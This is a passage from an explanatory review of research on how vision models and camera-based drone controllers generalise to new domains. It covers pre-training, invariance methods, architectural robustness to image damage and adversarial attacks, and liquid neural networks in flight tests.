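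The choice of pre-trained weights made a much larger difference. ERM++ with a vision transformer averaged 65.3% with ImageNet weights, 76.9% with CLIP weights, and 78.6% with weights from DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images without labels or captions. The amount of data isn't the only factor, because DINOv2 was trained on fewer images than CLIP. Four ResNet-50 networks pre-trained on ImageNet with different recipes ranged from 62.3% to 68.4%, and the lowest-scoring one was among the most accurate on ImageNet itself.

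DINOv2 also helped on the hospital tumour patches, which look very different from web images. At unseen hospitals, ERM++ scored 95.9% with DINOv2 and 89.4% with the ResNet-50. Zero-shot CLIP scored 55.3%, close to guessing, so fine-tuning was essential.

### Pre-training inside the benchmark

If pre-training matters this much, a benchmark meant to compare training methods may partly measure how well each method preserves what the network learned in pre-training. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, think this happens in DomainBed, where the networks for photographs and artworks start from ImageNet weights learned with class labels. On Office-Home, training only the last layer gave 67.9% and fine-tuning the whole network gave 65.5%, so learning more from the training domains made the result worse. On the sketches in PACS, which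 look least like ImageNet, fine-tuning the whole network gave 77.1%, far better than the 45.9% from training only the last layer.

Yu and colleagues interpret the Office-Home result as leakage of information about the test domain. Damage from fine-tuning could also explain it, and they cite theoretical work supporting this explanation. The two explanations are compatible, since fine-tuning can only damage knowledge that pre-training has supplied.

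Their remedy is to start training from weights learned without class labels, or from scratch, and to test each trained model on more than one new domain where the dataset allows it. Testing on several domains makes it harder to tune a method to one of them. When they retested ten methods this way, with a ResNet-50 pre-trained without labels, the rankings changed a lot. Fishr and SagNet fell from third and fourth to eighth and ninth, below ERM. CORAL stayed ahead of ERM, by 67.8% to 65.7%, and IRM was slightly behind ERM at 65.5%.

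With a vision transformer, second through sixth place were within 0.2 points of each other, so their order means little. SWAD came first on every leaderboard and beat ERM by 2.0 to 3.3 points on the three main ones. Like ERM++, it averages weights and does not rely on differences between domains.

### Images that CLIP had and had not learned

The best recent methods start from CLIP, so their high scores might come mostly from CLIP's pre-training. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues tested this in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) by measuring how well CLIP had learned each test image before any fine-tuning. Their alignment score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and of a text that names its class, such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP's training raises this similarity for matching pairs. Their Alignment Hypothesis is that a model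 fine-tuned on other domains will have high accuracy in a new domain if and only if this score was high before fine-tuning.

The researchers grouped test images by score and measured the accuracy of a recent method in each group. Accuracy was close to zero for some low-scoring groups and close to perfect for high-scoring ones. Similarity to the nearest image in LAION-400M, the web collection used for pre-training, predicted accuracy much less well than the score did. A similar picture in the training data apparently doesn't help much unless the model also learned to connect such pictures with the right words.

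Teterwak and colleagues then used the score to divide the five DomainBed datasets. They discarded images scoring below 0.15, because too many had wrong labels, and above 0.40, because many contained the class name as written text. They split the rest at 0.21, where accuracy began to climb, and called the two parts DomainBed-IP (in-pretraining) and DomainBed-OOP (out-of-pretraining). They admit this threshold is somewhat subjective. They trained each method on the full training domains and split only the test images.

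| Method | Well-learned images (IP) | Poorly learned images (OOP) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| Weight averaging | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| MIRO | 81.7% | 52.4% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| Model also trained on the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Every method did much better on the well-learned images than on the poorly learned ones. CLIPood, which keeps its weights and outputs close to CLIP's, was the best single method on both sets, but an older combination of methods matched it on the poorly learned images. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit pre-trained features and don't learn new ones that generalise.

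The first half of that conclusion has good support. Ordinary fine-tuning made CLIP 7.9 points worse on the well-learned images, and the methods that did best limit how much fine-tuning can change the model. CORAL, which is instead designed to learn what the domains have in common, did slightly worse than ERM on both parts.

The claim that the methods learn nothing new is harder to defend. CLIPood beat zero-shot CLIP by 5.7 points on the well-learned images and by 9.0 on the poorly learned ones, which it could not have done just by preserving what CLIP knew. Some of this gain is expected, since the researchers chose the poorly learned images because CLIP did badly on them, which left more room to improve. CLIPood also beat ERM by 10.1 points on those images, but that baseline may be weak, given how much ERM++ gained from better training.

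The poorly learned images are also harder, since even the model trained on the test domain lost 15 points on them. In most of the datasets, low scores tended to go with small objects, such as a car in a picture mostly filled by old buildings. Camera-trap images also account for about two-thirds of CLIPood's average shortfall against the model trained on the test domain. On the poorly learned camera-trap images, CLIPood scored 19.9% and that model scored 83.2%, but on the poorly learned Office-Home images CLIPood was two points ahead. The split is good evidence that pre-training predicts where these methods succeed, but the average exaggerates how badly they fail on poorly learned images.

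### Where invariance methods help

DomainBed mostly contains changes of style or place, which affect many features at once. IRM should have a better chance when one simple misleading signal clearly varies in strength between training domains. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested IRM and GroupDRO, which gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors. They used coloured digits, hair colour in CelebA (where the misleading signal is gender) and waterbirds (where it is the background). The table shows accuracy on the worst group.

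| Dataset and setting | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, colour bias equal in all training domains | 54% | 61% | – |
| Coloured digits, colour bias very different between domains | 76% | 84% | – |
| CelebA, strong bias | 76% | 82% | 85% |
| CelebA, shared bias removed | 89% | 90% | 91% |
| Waterbirds, strong bias | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| Waterbirds, shared bias removed | 84% | 86% | 87% |

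IRM beat ordinary training in every row, by six to eight points where the misleading signal was strong and by one or two points where the researchers had removed the shared bias.

Zhou and colleagues also worked out how much data invariant learning needs, for a linear model with normally distributed data. The critical number of examples per domain is proportional to

k(d − k) / (Eγ²)

where d is the number of feature dimensions, k is the number of stable ones, E is the number of domains, and γ measures how much the misleading signal differs between domains. Doubling γ cuts the data needed to a quarter, whereas doubling the number of domains only halves it. If γ is zero in this model, no amount of data can separate stable features from spurious ones. The formula also requires the domains to vary in every spurious direction, which is easier to achieve with one colour than with everything that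 distinguishes a photograph from a painting. Even with enough data, the search itself may be too slow, though Zhou and colleagues show this only for specially constructed cases and under an unproven assumption about a related problem.

The experiments fit the theory only partly. IRM gained seven points on coloured digits even when the colour bias was the same in all training domains, so the domains contained no information about which feature was stable. Something else must have helped, perhaps a general regularising effect of the penalty. The digits also seem to have been easier than in the original Colored MNIST, where shape alone can't give more than 75%. In one of Zhou and colleagues' settings, with 2,000 training images, a model given the digits in grey scored 93.0% on the shifted test, IRM 91.0% and ERM 90.0%. With 500 images the scores were 82.0%, 72.0% and 69.0%, so IRM recovered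 less than a quarter of the accuracy that ERM lost because of colour.

For a developer, the most useful suggestion is to check the data first. Zhou and colleagues recommend training an ordinary model and measuring how much the correlation between each of its features and the label varies across domains. If these correlations hardly vary, they advise collecting more varied domains before trying a new method.

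### Do causal features generalise better?

IRM is designed to find causal features in raw data such as pixels. With tabular data, researchers can pick causal features by hand, which allows a more direct test of the idea behind IRM. Nastl and Hardt (2024) did this in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* for 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they chose the columns that plausibly influence the outcome, trained some models on those columns alone and others on every column, and tested both kinds in other domains.

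Models that used every column were more accurate than models that used only the causal columns in all 16 tasks, in both the original and the new domains. Nastl and Hardt also found that the causal models' accuracy fell at least as much between domains. Training methods based on causal ideas did no better than standard models given the same causal columns, and algorithms that search for causes automatically either failed to run or chose columns that were no better. These conclusions held when the researchers allowed for mistakes in their choice of causal columns.

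*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that several of the causal features related differently to the outcome across domains. The theory assumes that this relation stays fixed. On this view, the assumption failed in the experiment, so the results don't show that causal predictors generalise badly when it holds. Many non-causal features were stable, and discarding them only removed useful information.

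The objection is fair, and it explains why the theory and the data can both be right. In the example by Arjovsky and colleagues, the causal rule does best because X₂ may change without limit. In the 16 tasks, the non-causal features changed too little to make using them harmful. Using only causal features therefore protects against extreme changes but reduces accuracy if those changes don't occur. But a developer usually can't check in advance whether the causal relation will hold in a new domain, and the 16 tasks suggest that developers shouldn't assume it will.

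## Does architecture add robustness once data and training are matched?

Most training methods designed for unseen domains have done little better than well-tuned ordinary training. Developers can also change a network's architecture, and many papers report that one architecture is more robust than another. But the networks they compare often also differ in size, training data or training recipe. Researchers need a matched comparison, in which everything else is equal, to isolate the effect of the architecture.

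### Transformers and convolutional networks

By 2021, some papers had concluded that vision transformers were much more robust than convolutional networks. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) argued in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that the comparisons were unfair. A typical study compared ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, with a transformer that had about 86 million and was trained with a different recipe. Bai and colleagues instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters. They trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs (passes through the data), and the two reached almost the same accuracy, 76.9% for ResNet-50 and 76.8% for DeiT-S.

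A convolutional network matched a transformer's robustness to adversarial attacks once it used the same activation function. Bai and colleagues trained both networks on images altered to cause errors, a method called adversarial training. The transformer, DeiT-S, then classified 40.3% of attacked images correctly, while the convolutional network, ResNet-50, classified 32.3%. ResNet-50 normally uses the ReLU activation function, which has a sharp corner at zero. When the researchers replaced it with GELU, the smooth function that transformers use, ResNet-50 also reached 40.3%.

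Another attack pastes small textured patches over an image. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S scored 47.7% against this attack and ResNet-50 scored 19.7%. Adding two of the transformer's augmentations to ResNet-50's training raised its score to 52.4%. Most of that gain came from CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another, so ResNet-50 had already been trained on similarly altered images.

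The transformer kept a lead on shifted images. Bai and colleagues tried several training recipes for ResNet-50 and picked the one that did best on the shifted tests. One of these tests, Stylized-ImageNet, removes an image's local texture but keeps its overall shapes.

| Test | ResNet-50, usual recipe | ResNet-50, best recipe | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 76.9% | 75.7% | 76.8% |
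| ImageNet-A accuracy | 3.2% | 6.3% | 12.2% |
| Stylized-ImageNet accuracy | 8.3% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| ImageNet-C error score (lower is better) | 57.9 | 52.3 | 48.0 |

In Bai and colleagues' results, the better recipe closed about a third of the gap on ImageNet-A and more than half of it on the other two shifted tests, though they describe its effect on these tests as subtle.

They credit the rest to self-attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from distant parts of an image. As evidence, they report that a ResNet-50 trained to imitate DeiT-S scored only 5.2% on ImageNet-A, while a DeiT-S trained to imitate ResNet-50 scored 10.9%. Their hybrid network, with transformer layers on top of convolutional ones, beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 points on Stylized-ImageNet, but did worse than DeiT-S.

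The size of the lead is uncertain. ImageNet-A puts any ResNet-50 at a disadvantage because it consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Bai and colleagues also compared DeiT-S with a ResNet-101 of nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, using a longer training run of 300 epochs. DeiT-S led by only 1.6 points on ImageNet-A and about three points on each of the other tests, although the ResNet-101 had twice as many parameters.

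Self-attention may not be the cause either, because a transformer differs from a ResNet in many other ways. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022), some of the same researchers built purely convolutional networks with other features of transformers. These networks cut the image into patches, use larger filters, and have fewer activation and normalisation layers. On shifted images, they were at least as robust as transformers. So architecture does seem to matter once data and training recipe are similar, but the features that help aren't limited to one family of networks.

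### A comparison of 40 pre-trained networks

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers far more networks, but only to find which pre-trained network is the best starting point for adversarial training on a small dataset. The researchers fine-tuned 40 pre-trained networks, representing 19 architectures, on each of six datasets with two training objectives and three fine-tuning protocols. They tested the fine-tuned networks on unaltered images, on three kinds of adversarial change, and on common damage such as blur, noise and snow, which gave 7,200 measurements.

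With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, a convolutional network came first on all six datasets. The best network overall was a large ConvNeXt pretrained on the labelled images of ImageNet-22k, a bigger version of ImageNet. It averaged about 66% accuracy across all datasets and tests. Hybrids of convolution and attention came second and third, and also did best among the smallest networks. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network redesigned with ideas from transformers, so its success fits the 2022 result.

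Pre-training also mattered, and the best kind depended on how much fine-tuning followed. With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, ordinary supervised pre-training on large datasets did best, and a ConvNeXt with CLIP-style pre-training came fourth. With five epochs, or when the researchers trained only the last layer, adversarially pre-trained networks took the top three places. The best of those networks came ninth under 50 epochs of full fine-tuning.

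The study doesn't isolate architecture, because the researchers used published networks whose pre-training differed. They also tuned each network within a fixed limit on compute, so networks that need less compute to train could get more tuning attempts. The training objective also affected the ranking. The TRADES objective, which penalises a network for changing its answer when someone alters the image, helped convolutional and hybrid networks compared with classic adversarial training, but made little difference on average to attention-based ones.

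The results also don't contradict Bai and colleagues' finding about shifted images, because all 40 networks had adversarial fine-tuning and all the alterations were synthetic. Taori and colleagues had found that robustness to synthetic changes is a weak predictor of robustness to natural shifts. The researchers who tested the 40 networks acknowledge this, but cite later work in which the link was stronger for a wide range of synthetic changes.

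### Copying the visual cortex

Some researchers look to the brain for network designs. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of how neuroscience could make AI safer, points out that people perform well even in conditions far from their past experience. If this ability depends partly on the brain's structure, a network with a similar structure might share it. People are also hard to fool with the tiny pixel changes that fool ordinary networks. The usual defence, adversarial training, takes a lot of computation because developers have to generate altered images throughout training, and it tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images. A built-in defence could avoid much of the extra computation and lost accuracy.

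The comparison with people is less persuasive for image distortions than it used to be, because the best models in the LAION-C experiments matched or beat people on most of them. It is still persuasive for adversarial changes.

A well-known brain-inspired network is VOneNet, which Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced in 2020. It replaces the first layer of a convolutional network with a model of V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. The V1 block has three stages:

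1. A set of fixed filters. Each filter is a small patch of stripes that fades towards its edges, and it responds to edges of a particular orientation and width. The designers took the mix of orientations, widths and sizes from recordings of monkey neurons, and training doesn't change them.
2. A nonlinearity. Some units, modelled on "simple cells", pass on only positive responses. Others, modelled on "complex cells", respond to a striped pattern wherever exactly the stripes fall.
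3. Noise. In a living neuron, the variance of the response is roughly equal to its average. A neuron that fires four times on average therefore typically varies by about two, and the block adds random noise of a similar kind.

An ordinary network then processes the output. Dapello and colleagues reported that the block made networks more robust to image noise and about as resistant to attack as adversarially trained ones.

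A controlled follow-up, *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira, 2023), gives some evidence that architecture helps with damaged images. It removed the noise stage and put the rest of the block in front of a ResNet18. One version drew its filters from the monkey data, and another drew them evenly from the same range. The study trained four copies of each, along with a plain ResNet18, on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small pictures. On damaged test images, the version based on monkey data was 7.85% more accurate than the plain network in relative terms. The version with evenly drawn filters was 8.72% less accurate than the monkey version, so it was no better than the plain network.

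If a plain network classified 25% of damaged images correctly, a relative gain of 7.85% would raise that to only about 27%. Both V1 versions also lost some accuracy on undamaged images. The comparison between the two is well matched, though, since only the mix of filters differs, and the monkey version did better on all 15 types of damage. The word "necessary" in the title is too strong, because the team tried only one alternative to the monkey data.

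*Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (Su and Kempe, 2023) challenged the claim about attacks. It found that the original tests had limited the adversary to changes one-sixteenth of the standard size. Su and Kempe put the V1 block in front of a small convolutional network, trained it on CIFAR-10 and tested it with standard limits. For comparison, they replaced the block with a wavelet transform, a fixed mathematical procedure that breaks an image into patterns at several scales, and added plain random noise of equal strength everywhere. They used PGD, a common attack, and AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, in a version adapted to networks with randomness.

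| Network | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 block with noise | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| V1 block without noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Wavelets with noise | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Wavelets without noise | 76.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary network with adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

An adversary can choose whichever attack works best, so a network's worst-case accuracy is no higher than its lowest score across the attacks tested. For the V1 block, that score is 9.5%. A classifier that gave every image the same label would score 10% under any attack, because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes.

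The wavelets used no data from monkeys and did better, with almost the same accuracy on unaltered images. But both designs needed noise. Noise alone wasn't enough, since Su and Kempe's combination of noise and fixed random filters scored close to zero under PGD. Their networks were very small and they tested on only one dataset, which limits how far the results apply to larger VOneNets.

These results are compatible with those of Barbulescu and colleagues. The filters based on monkey data seem to help a little with ordinary image damage even without noise, while resistance to attack requires noise but not the monkey data.

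### Gradient masking and randomness

The noisy networks kept much higher accuracy under AutoAttack than under PGD, even though AutoAttack is supposed to be a demanding test. An attack can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to a network's robustness.

Most attacks decide how to alter an image using gradients, which measure how much the network's error would change if each pixel changed slightly. Gradient masking means that a network's gradients are useless for this purpose, perhaps because they are almost zero, extremely large or very noisy. Images that fool the network still exist close to the original, but the attack doesn't find them. A high score then reflects the weakness of the attack, and a better attack could still defeat the network.

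*Adversarial Defense via Neural Oscillation inspired Gradient Masking* (2022) describes artificial neurons, modelled on oscillations in the brain, that withstood attacks better than standard ones. The paper attributes the improvement over an earlier version to gradients so steep that they make attacks less effective.

Randomness makes robustness harder to test. If a network adds new noise each time it runs, its gradient also changes, and a single measurement can point the wrong way. Testers therefore average the gradient over many runs. Su and Kempe averaged ten runs at each step of PGD. Noise can also provide real protection. In randomised smoothing, developers add noise to the input and can then prove a limit on how much an adversary can achieve. A network that relies on noise should therefore be tested more carefully, but its robustness may still be real.

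An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as much damage as someone who prepared the altered images on a different network. If the transferred images do more damage, the direct attack has missed something, which may be a sign of masking. *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (2025) applies this check to a network whose internal states tend to move closer together as it computes. On handwritten digits, the strongest direct attack reduced accuracy to 64.9%, while transferred images left it at 89.3%. The direct attack did more damage, as expected, so the check gave no sign of masking.

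### Networks of oscillators

Much larger claims about resistance to attack come from networks made of oscillators. Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, introduced a design called AKOrN and described it as "robust by design". It builds on the Kuramoto model from physics, which describes how things such as flashing fireflies fall into step. Each oscillator i has a phase θᵢ, its position in its cycle, which changes at the rate

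ωᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here ωᵢ is oscillator i's natural speed, and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection to oscillator j. A positive connection pulls two oscillators together, and a negative one pushes them apart. Suppose two oscillators have no natural speed, start at 0° and 90°, and are joined by a connection of strength 1. They move towards each other equally fast and meet at 45°.

In AKOrN, each oscillator is an arrow of length 1 in N dimensions. The image pushes every arrow, the arrows influence one another through learned connections for a few steps, and the network reads out features from their relative directions. The intuition about robustness is that if an adversary disturbs a few arrows, their neighbours can pull them back into agreement.

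*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robustness of this kind comes from the architecture or from pre-training. Its method, Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL), combines AKOrN with pre-training in which a network learns, without labels, to predict its representation of one altered copy of an image from another. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy for networks trained without adversarial training.

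| Network | Predictive pre-training | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 82.17% | 0.31% |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 82.04% | 0.17% |
| AKOrN | No | 84.99% | 64.98% |
| AKOrN (OPL) | Yes | 86.81% | 76.63% |

Without the predictive pre-training, swapping a ResNet-50 for AKOrN raised accuracy under attack from 0.31% to 64.98%, which on its face is the clearest evidence for architecture in the debate. Pre-training did not improve the ResNet-50's accuracy under attack but added almost 12 points to AKOrN's. OPL also needed about 1/358 as much computation to train as one of the leading adversarially trained models. The ResNet-50 was a weak baseline, since Miyato and colleagues' smaller ResNet-18 reached 94.4% on unaltered images, but the ResNet-18 also scored zero under attack.

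Habibi and colleagues used the version of AutoAttack for randomized networks and averaged each gradient over 20 runs. This protocol is widely used, but the same kind of test gave the V1 block a score 18 points higher than PGD did, so they ran several further checks. OPL scored 76.10% under PGD, almost the same as under AutoAttack. A gradient-free attack did less damage than either, as expected. A version of OPL without randomness scored 76.81%, so noise doesn't explain the result.

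When Habibi and colleagues tested OPL on transferred images, which they had altered using a ResNet-50, its accuracy fell to 70.59%, about six points lower than under AutoAttack. The direct attack had therefore missed harmful images that it could have found, and OPL's worst-case accuracy is at most 70.59%. The team acknowledges that stronger attacks might reduce it further. This result casts doubt on their claim that OPL leads the best earlier defence of this kind, which scored 71.29%, by 5.34 points. The benefit of pre-training also shrinks on this test, from almost 12 points to 3.5.

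AKOrN without predictive pre-training passed the check, with 67.05% on transferred images and 64.98% under AutoAttack. Miyato and colleagues reported 64.9% for a similar network, so two separate groups got almost the same result. But both used AutoAttack with averaged gradients, and an attack designed specifically for oscillators might be more effective. The results for OPL so far seem to come only from its designers.

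The robustness also disappears when the arrows have four dimensions instead of two. In the same setup, the four-dimensional version scored 92.06% on unaltered images but 0.03% under attack. Habibi and colleagues suggest that two-dimensional arrows are too tightly tied together for an adversary to move them separately, but they haven't tested this explanation and have no theory that predicts which settings will work. They also list two runs with identical settings that scored 75.85% and 30.13% under attack. Unless this is a misprint, a developer couldn't rely on the design without testing each trained network.

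These results all concern worst-case robustness. Oscillators have a much smaller advantage on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same kinds of damage as ImageNet-C to CIFAR-10 images. Miyato and colleagues gave a ResNet-18 and AKOrN the same kind of pre-training and similar augmentation. On damaged images, the ResNet-18 scored 81.5%, an AKOrN built from convolutions scored 83.0%, and one that also used attention scored 86.4%. A compressed conventional network in the same comparison scored 92.8% on damaged images and 0% under attack. In Habibi and colleagues' test, OPL scored 82.61%, about two points more than AKOrN alone.

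An ablation by Miyato and colleagues shows a sharper difference between the two kinds of robustness. AKOrN normally discards the part of each push that points along an arrow's current direction, keeping only the part that turns it. Without this operation, accuracy under attack fell from 64.9% to 0.1%, but accuracy rose from 78.3% to 82.4% on damaged images and from 84.6% to 89.9% on unaltered ones. With the operation, however, the network's confidence was a better guide to its accuracy on damaged images.

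Oscillators did much better on a shift in the difficulty of Sudoku puzzles. Miyato and colleagues trained networks on puzzles with 31 to 42 digits filled in and tested them on puzzles with 17 to 34. An ordinary transformer solved 5.2% of the harder puzzles. AKOrN solved 16.6%, and a similar network that repeats a self-attention layer without oscillators solved 14.1%, so the oscillators made little difference until both networks ran for more steps than in training. AKOrN then rose to 51.7% and the other network to 34.4%.

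AKOrN then reached 89.5% by solving each puzzle many times from different random starts and keeping the answer with the lowest "energy", a number that tends to fall as the oscillators settle. Low energy was a good sign of a correct answer, and the comparison network had no such signal. Most of the advantage came from extra computation at test time, which the architecture made more useful. These results don't show that the same would happen with photographs from a new camera.

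### Separating objects from their backgrounds

Object-centric learning tries to represent each object in a scene separately from the other objects and the background. A classifier could then use only the representation of the bird in a photograph and ignore the water behind it, which would remove a common spurious feature. The usual approach gives a network a limited number of "slots" and trains it to reconstruct an image, or features of the image, from them. The designers hope that each slot will come to represent one object without object labels.

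Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that general segmentation models, which divide an image into regions, separate objects much better than slot-based methods. In artificial scenes with 11 to 23 objects each, the best slot-based method scored 29.9 out of 100 for how closely its predicted outlines fit the real objects, while a segmentation model called HQES scored 63.8. HQES hadn't trained on these scenes. It had trained on about 151,000 images, so its success didn't come from an enormous dataset.

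To test whether this helps with classification, Rubinstein and colleagues built a simple pipeline called OCCAM. It uses a segmentation model to find the objects, puts each one on a plain grey background, and encodes each separately with CLIP. They got their best results by classifying the object for which CLIP gave the correct label the highest probability. This is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the correct label, and they present it as a measure of what the separated objects make possible. They also tried a realistic rule, which picks the object that a group of CLIP models is most certain about.

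The table shows results on four tests with misleading or unusual backgrounds. Scores for Waterbirds and UrbanCars are for the worst group, and the others are averages.

| Test | CLIP on the whole image | Slot-based method, realistic choice | HQES, realistic choice | HQES, choice using the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.6% | 83.8% | 86.8% | 96.0% |
| UrbanCars | 87.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 100.0% |
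| ImageNet-9 | 91.9% | 84.0% | 88.6% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet-D | 17.6% | 52.4% | 60.4% | 68.0% |

Segmentation with the realistic rule beat or tied the slot-based method on every test. It also beat plain CLIP on three of the four tests, with a very large gain on ImageNet-D, which places objects against unusual backgrounds. On ImageNet-9, cutting out the objects made CLIP worse because the rule sometimes selected the wrong one. Deciding which object matters is still hard, and is now harder than separating the objects.

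This comparison isn't matched either, because HQES was trained on images in which people had outlined the objects, while slot-based methods have to discover objects without such help. The comparison shows which tool a developer should use today, but not whether slots would do as well with the same labels. OCCAM also depends on pre-training at both stages, since CLIP learned to recognise the objects from broad data and HQES learned to find them from labelled outlines. The designers added a rule about which pixels CLIP receives, and that rule helps without any new training.

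Rubinstein and colleagues used the same pipeline to examine CounterAnimals, a test that compares photographs of animals in their usual surroundings, such as polar bears on snow, with photographs of them in unusual ones, such as dirt. CLIP was 15.0 points less accurate on the unusual photographs. When they removed the backgrounds, using the true label to choose the object, the gap was still 8.5 points. More than half of the apparent reliance on backgrounds may therefore arise because the animals themselves are harder to recognise in the unusual photographs, which no method for removing backgrounds could fix.

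## Do purpose-built controllers generalise better than pre-trained vision in drones and cars?

When a drone or car steers by camera, its commands determine what it sees next, which engineers call closed-loop control. A small steering error therefore produces an unfamiliar view, which can lead to a larger error. Image classifiers don't have this problem. Researchers have tried two main ways to make these controllers work in new surroundings. One uses a liquid neural network, a compact purpose-built design. The other runs each camera image through a large, frozen pre-trained model and trains only a small network, the policy, to turn the model's features into commands.

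### How a liquid neural network works

A recurrent network keeps an internal state, a list of numbers that it updates with each new video frame and that serves as its memory. Most recurrent networks update the state in fixed steps. In a liquid network the state x changes continuously, according to

dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x, I)] · x + f(x, I) · A

Here I is the input, τ is a base time constant, A is a learned number and f is a small neural network. A time constant is roughly how long a neuron takes to cover 63% of the distance to its resting level. In this equation it is 1/(1/τ + f), so it depends on the input, as does the resting level. Suppose τ is 4 seconds. When f is close to 0, the time constant is about 4 seconds and the resting level is close to 0. If a new image raises f to 0.75, the time constant falls to 1 second and the resting level becomes 0.75A.

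Solving this equation for every frame is slow. A faster variant, the closed-form continuous-time network (CfC), uses an approximate solution:

x(t) = σ(−f·t) · g + [1 − σ(−f·t)] · h

Here g and h are two more small networks, t is the elapsed time, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If f is 2, the state is an equal mix of g and h at the start, and 12% g and 88% h one second later. The older variant, the neural circuit policy (NCP), solves the differential equation numerically. Both use sparse wiring modelled on the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*.

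In *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023) give a causal reason to expect this design to generalise. A drone should fly forward because its task is to reach a chair, not because certain trees were usually in view when the human pilot flew forward. They cite an earlier proof that the liquid equation is a dynamic causal model if f is increasing, bounded and free of abrupt jumps. Dynamic causal models, which come from neuroscience, describe separately how outside inputs act on a system directly and how they change the interactions inside it.

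The proof concerns the form of the equation, though, not what a network learns from a given set of flights. If the same trees stood behind the chair in every training flight, nothing in the equation would lead the network to rely on the chair rather than the trees. Arjovsky and colleagues needed several varied training domains to make that distinction, even in theory. The liquid part of the drone's network also receives only 128 numbers that a convolutional network has extracted from the image. The case for liquid networks therefore depends on how well they perform in flight.

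### From the woods to a brick patio

A human pilot flew a drone towards several targets in a wood in summer, autumn and winter. Chahine and colleagues trained six networks to copy the pilot's commands from the camera images. They varied the images' brightness, contrast and colour, and simulated approaches by cropping recorded images more and more tightly around the target. All six networks began with the same small convolutional design. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a standard recurrent network with learned gates that control what information it keeps. Like the liquid networks, GRU-ODE and ODE-RNN work in continuous time, but they don't use the liquid equation. The TCN applies convolutions over time.

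In each test the drone started about 10 metres from a red camping chair. It had to come within 2 metres and keep the chair centred for 10 seconds. Each network made 40 flights at each of four sites: the training spot, another part of the woods, a campus lawn, and a brick patio with other chairs around, some of them red.

| Network | Training woods | Other woods | Lawn | Patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
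| CfC (liquid) | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% |
| NCP (liquid) | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| GRU-ODE | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| TCN | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The most useful comparison is between the CfC and the LSTM, because they performed about equally well in the woods. The CfC's lead on the patio is therefore hard to attribute to better flying in general. The TCN could hardly do the task where it had trained, so its failures elsewhere don't show whether it is robust.

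Forty flights leave a good deal of room for luck. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true success rate when a network succeeds in a share p of n flights:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p(1−p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The CfC reached the chair on the patio in 27 of 40 flights, which gives a range of about 52% to 80%. The LSTM's 11 flights give about 16% to 43%. The ranges don't overlap, so chance variation between flights is a poor explanation for the gap.

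The evidence for the other liquid network, the NCP, is weaker. On the lawn, the NCP succeeded in 23 flights and the LSTM in 25, which is no real difference. On the patio, the NCP's range is about 37% to 67%, which overlaps the LSTM's range at the lower end.

The networks' success rates differed more at longer distances. With the chair 20 metres away in the training woods, the CfC succeeded in nine of ten flights, the NCP in five and the LSTM in none. On a course with three chairs and several decoys, the CfC reached all three chairs in 14 of 20 attempts (70%), and the LSTM in 30%. When a black curtain covered half the chair, the CfC's success rate fell by about 30% in relative terms and the LSTM's by about 60%. The NCP's and ODE-RNN's rates stayed about the same, although the ODE-RNN's was already low.

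Chahine and colleagues also mapped which parts of the image the convolutional layers responded to most strongly. In the liquid networks' maps, the chair stood out from the start of the flight. The chair also stood out in the maps from some of the LSTM's failures, but the drone flew elsewhere, so a map that highlights the target doesn't guarantee that the drone will fly to it.

### What happens when the networks are retrained

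The Wilson intervals account for random variation between flights, but not between training runs. The researchers tuned each of the six architectures and flew one trained network from each. A network with the same architecture but a different random start in training might have flown quite differently.
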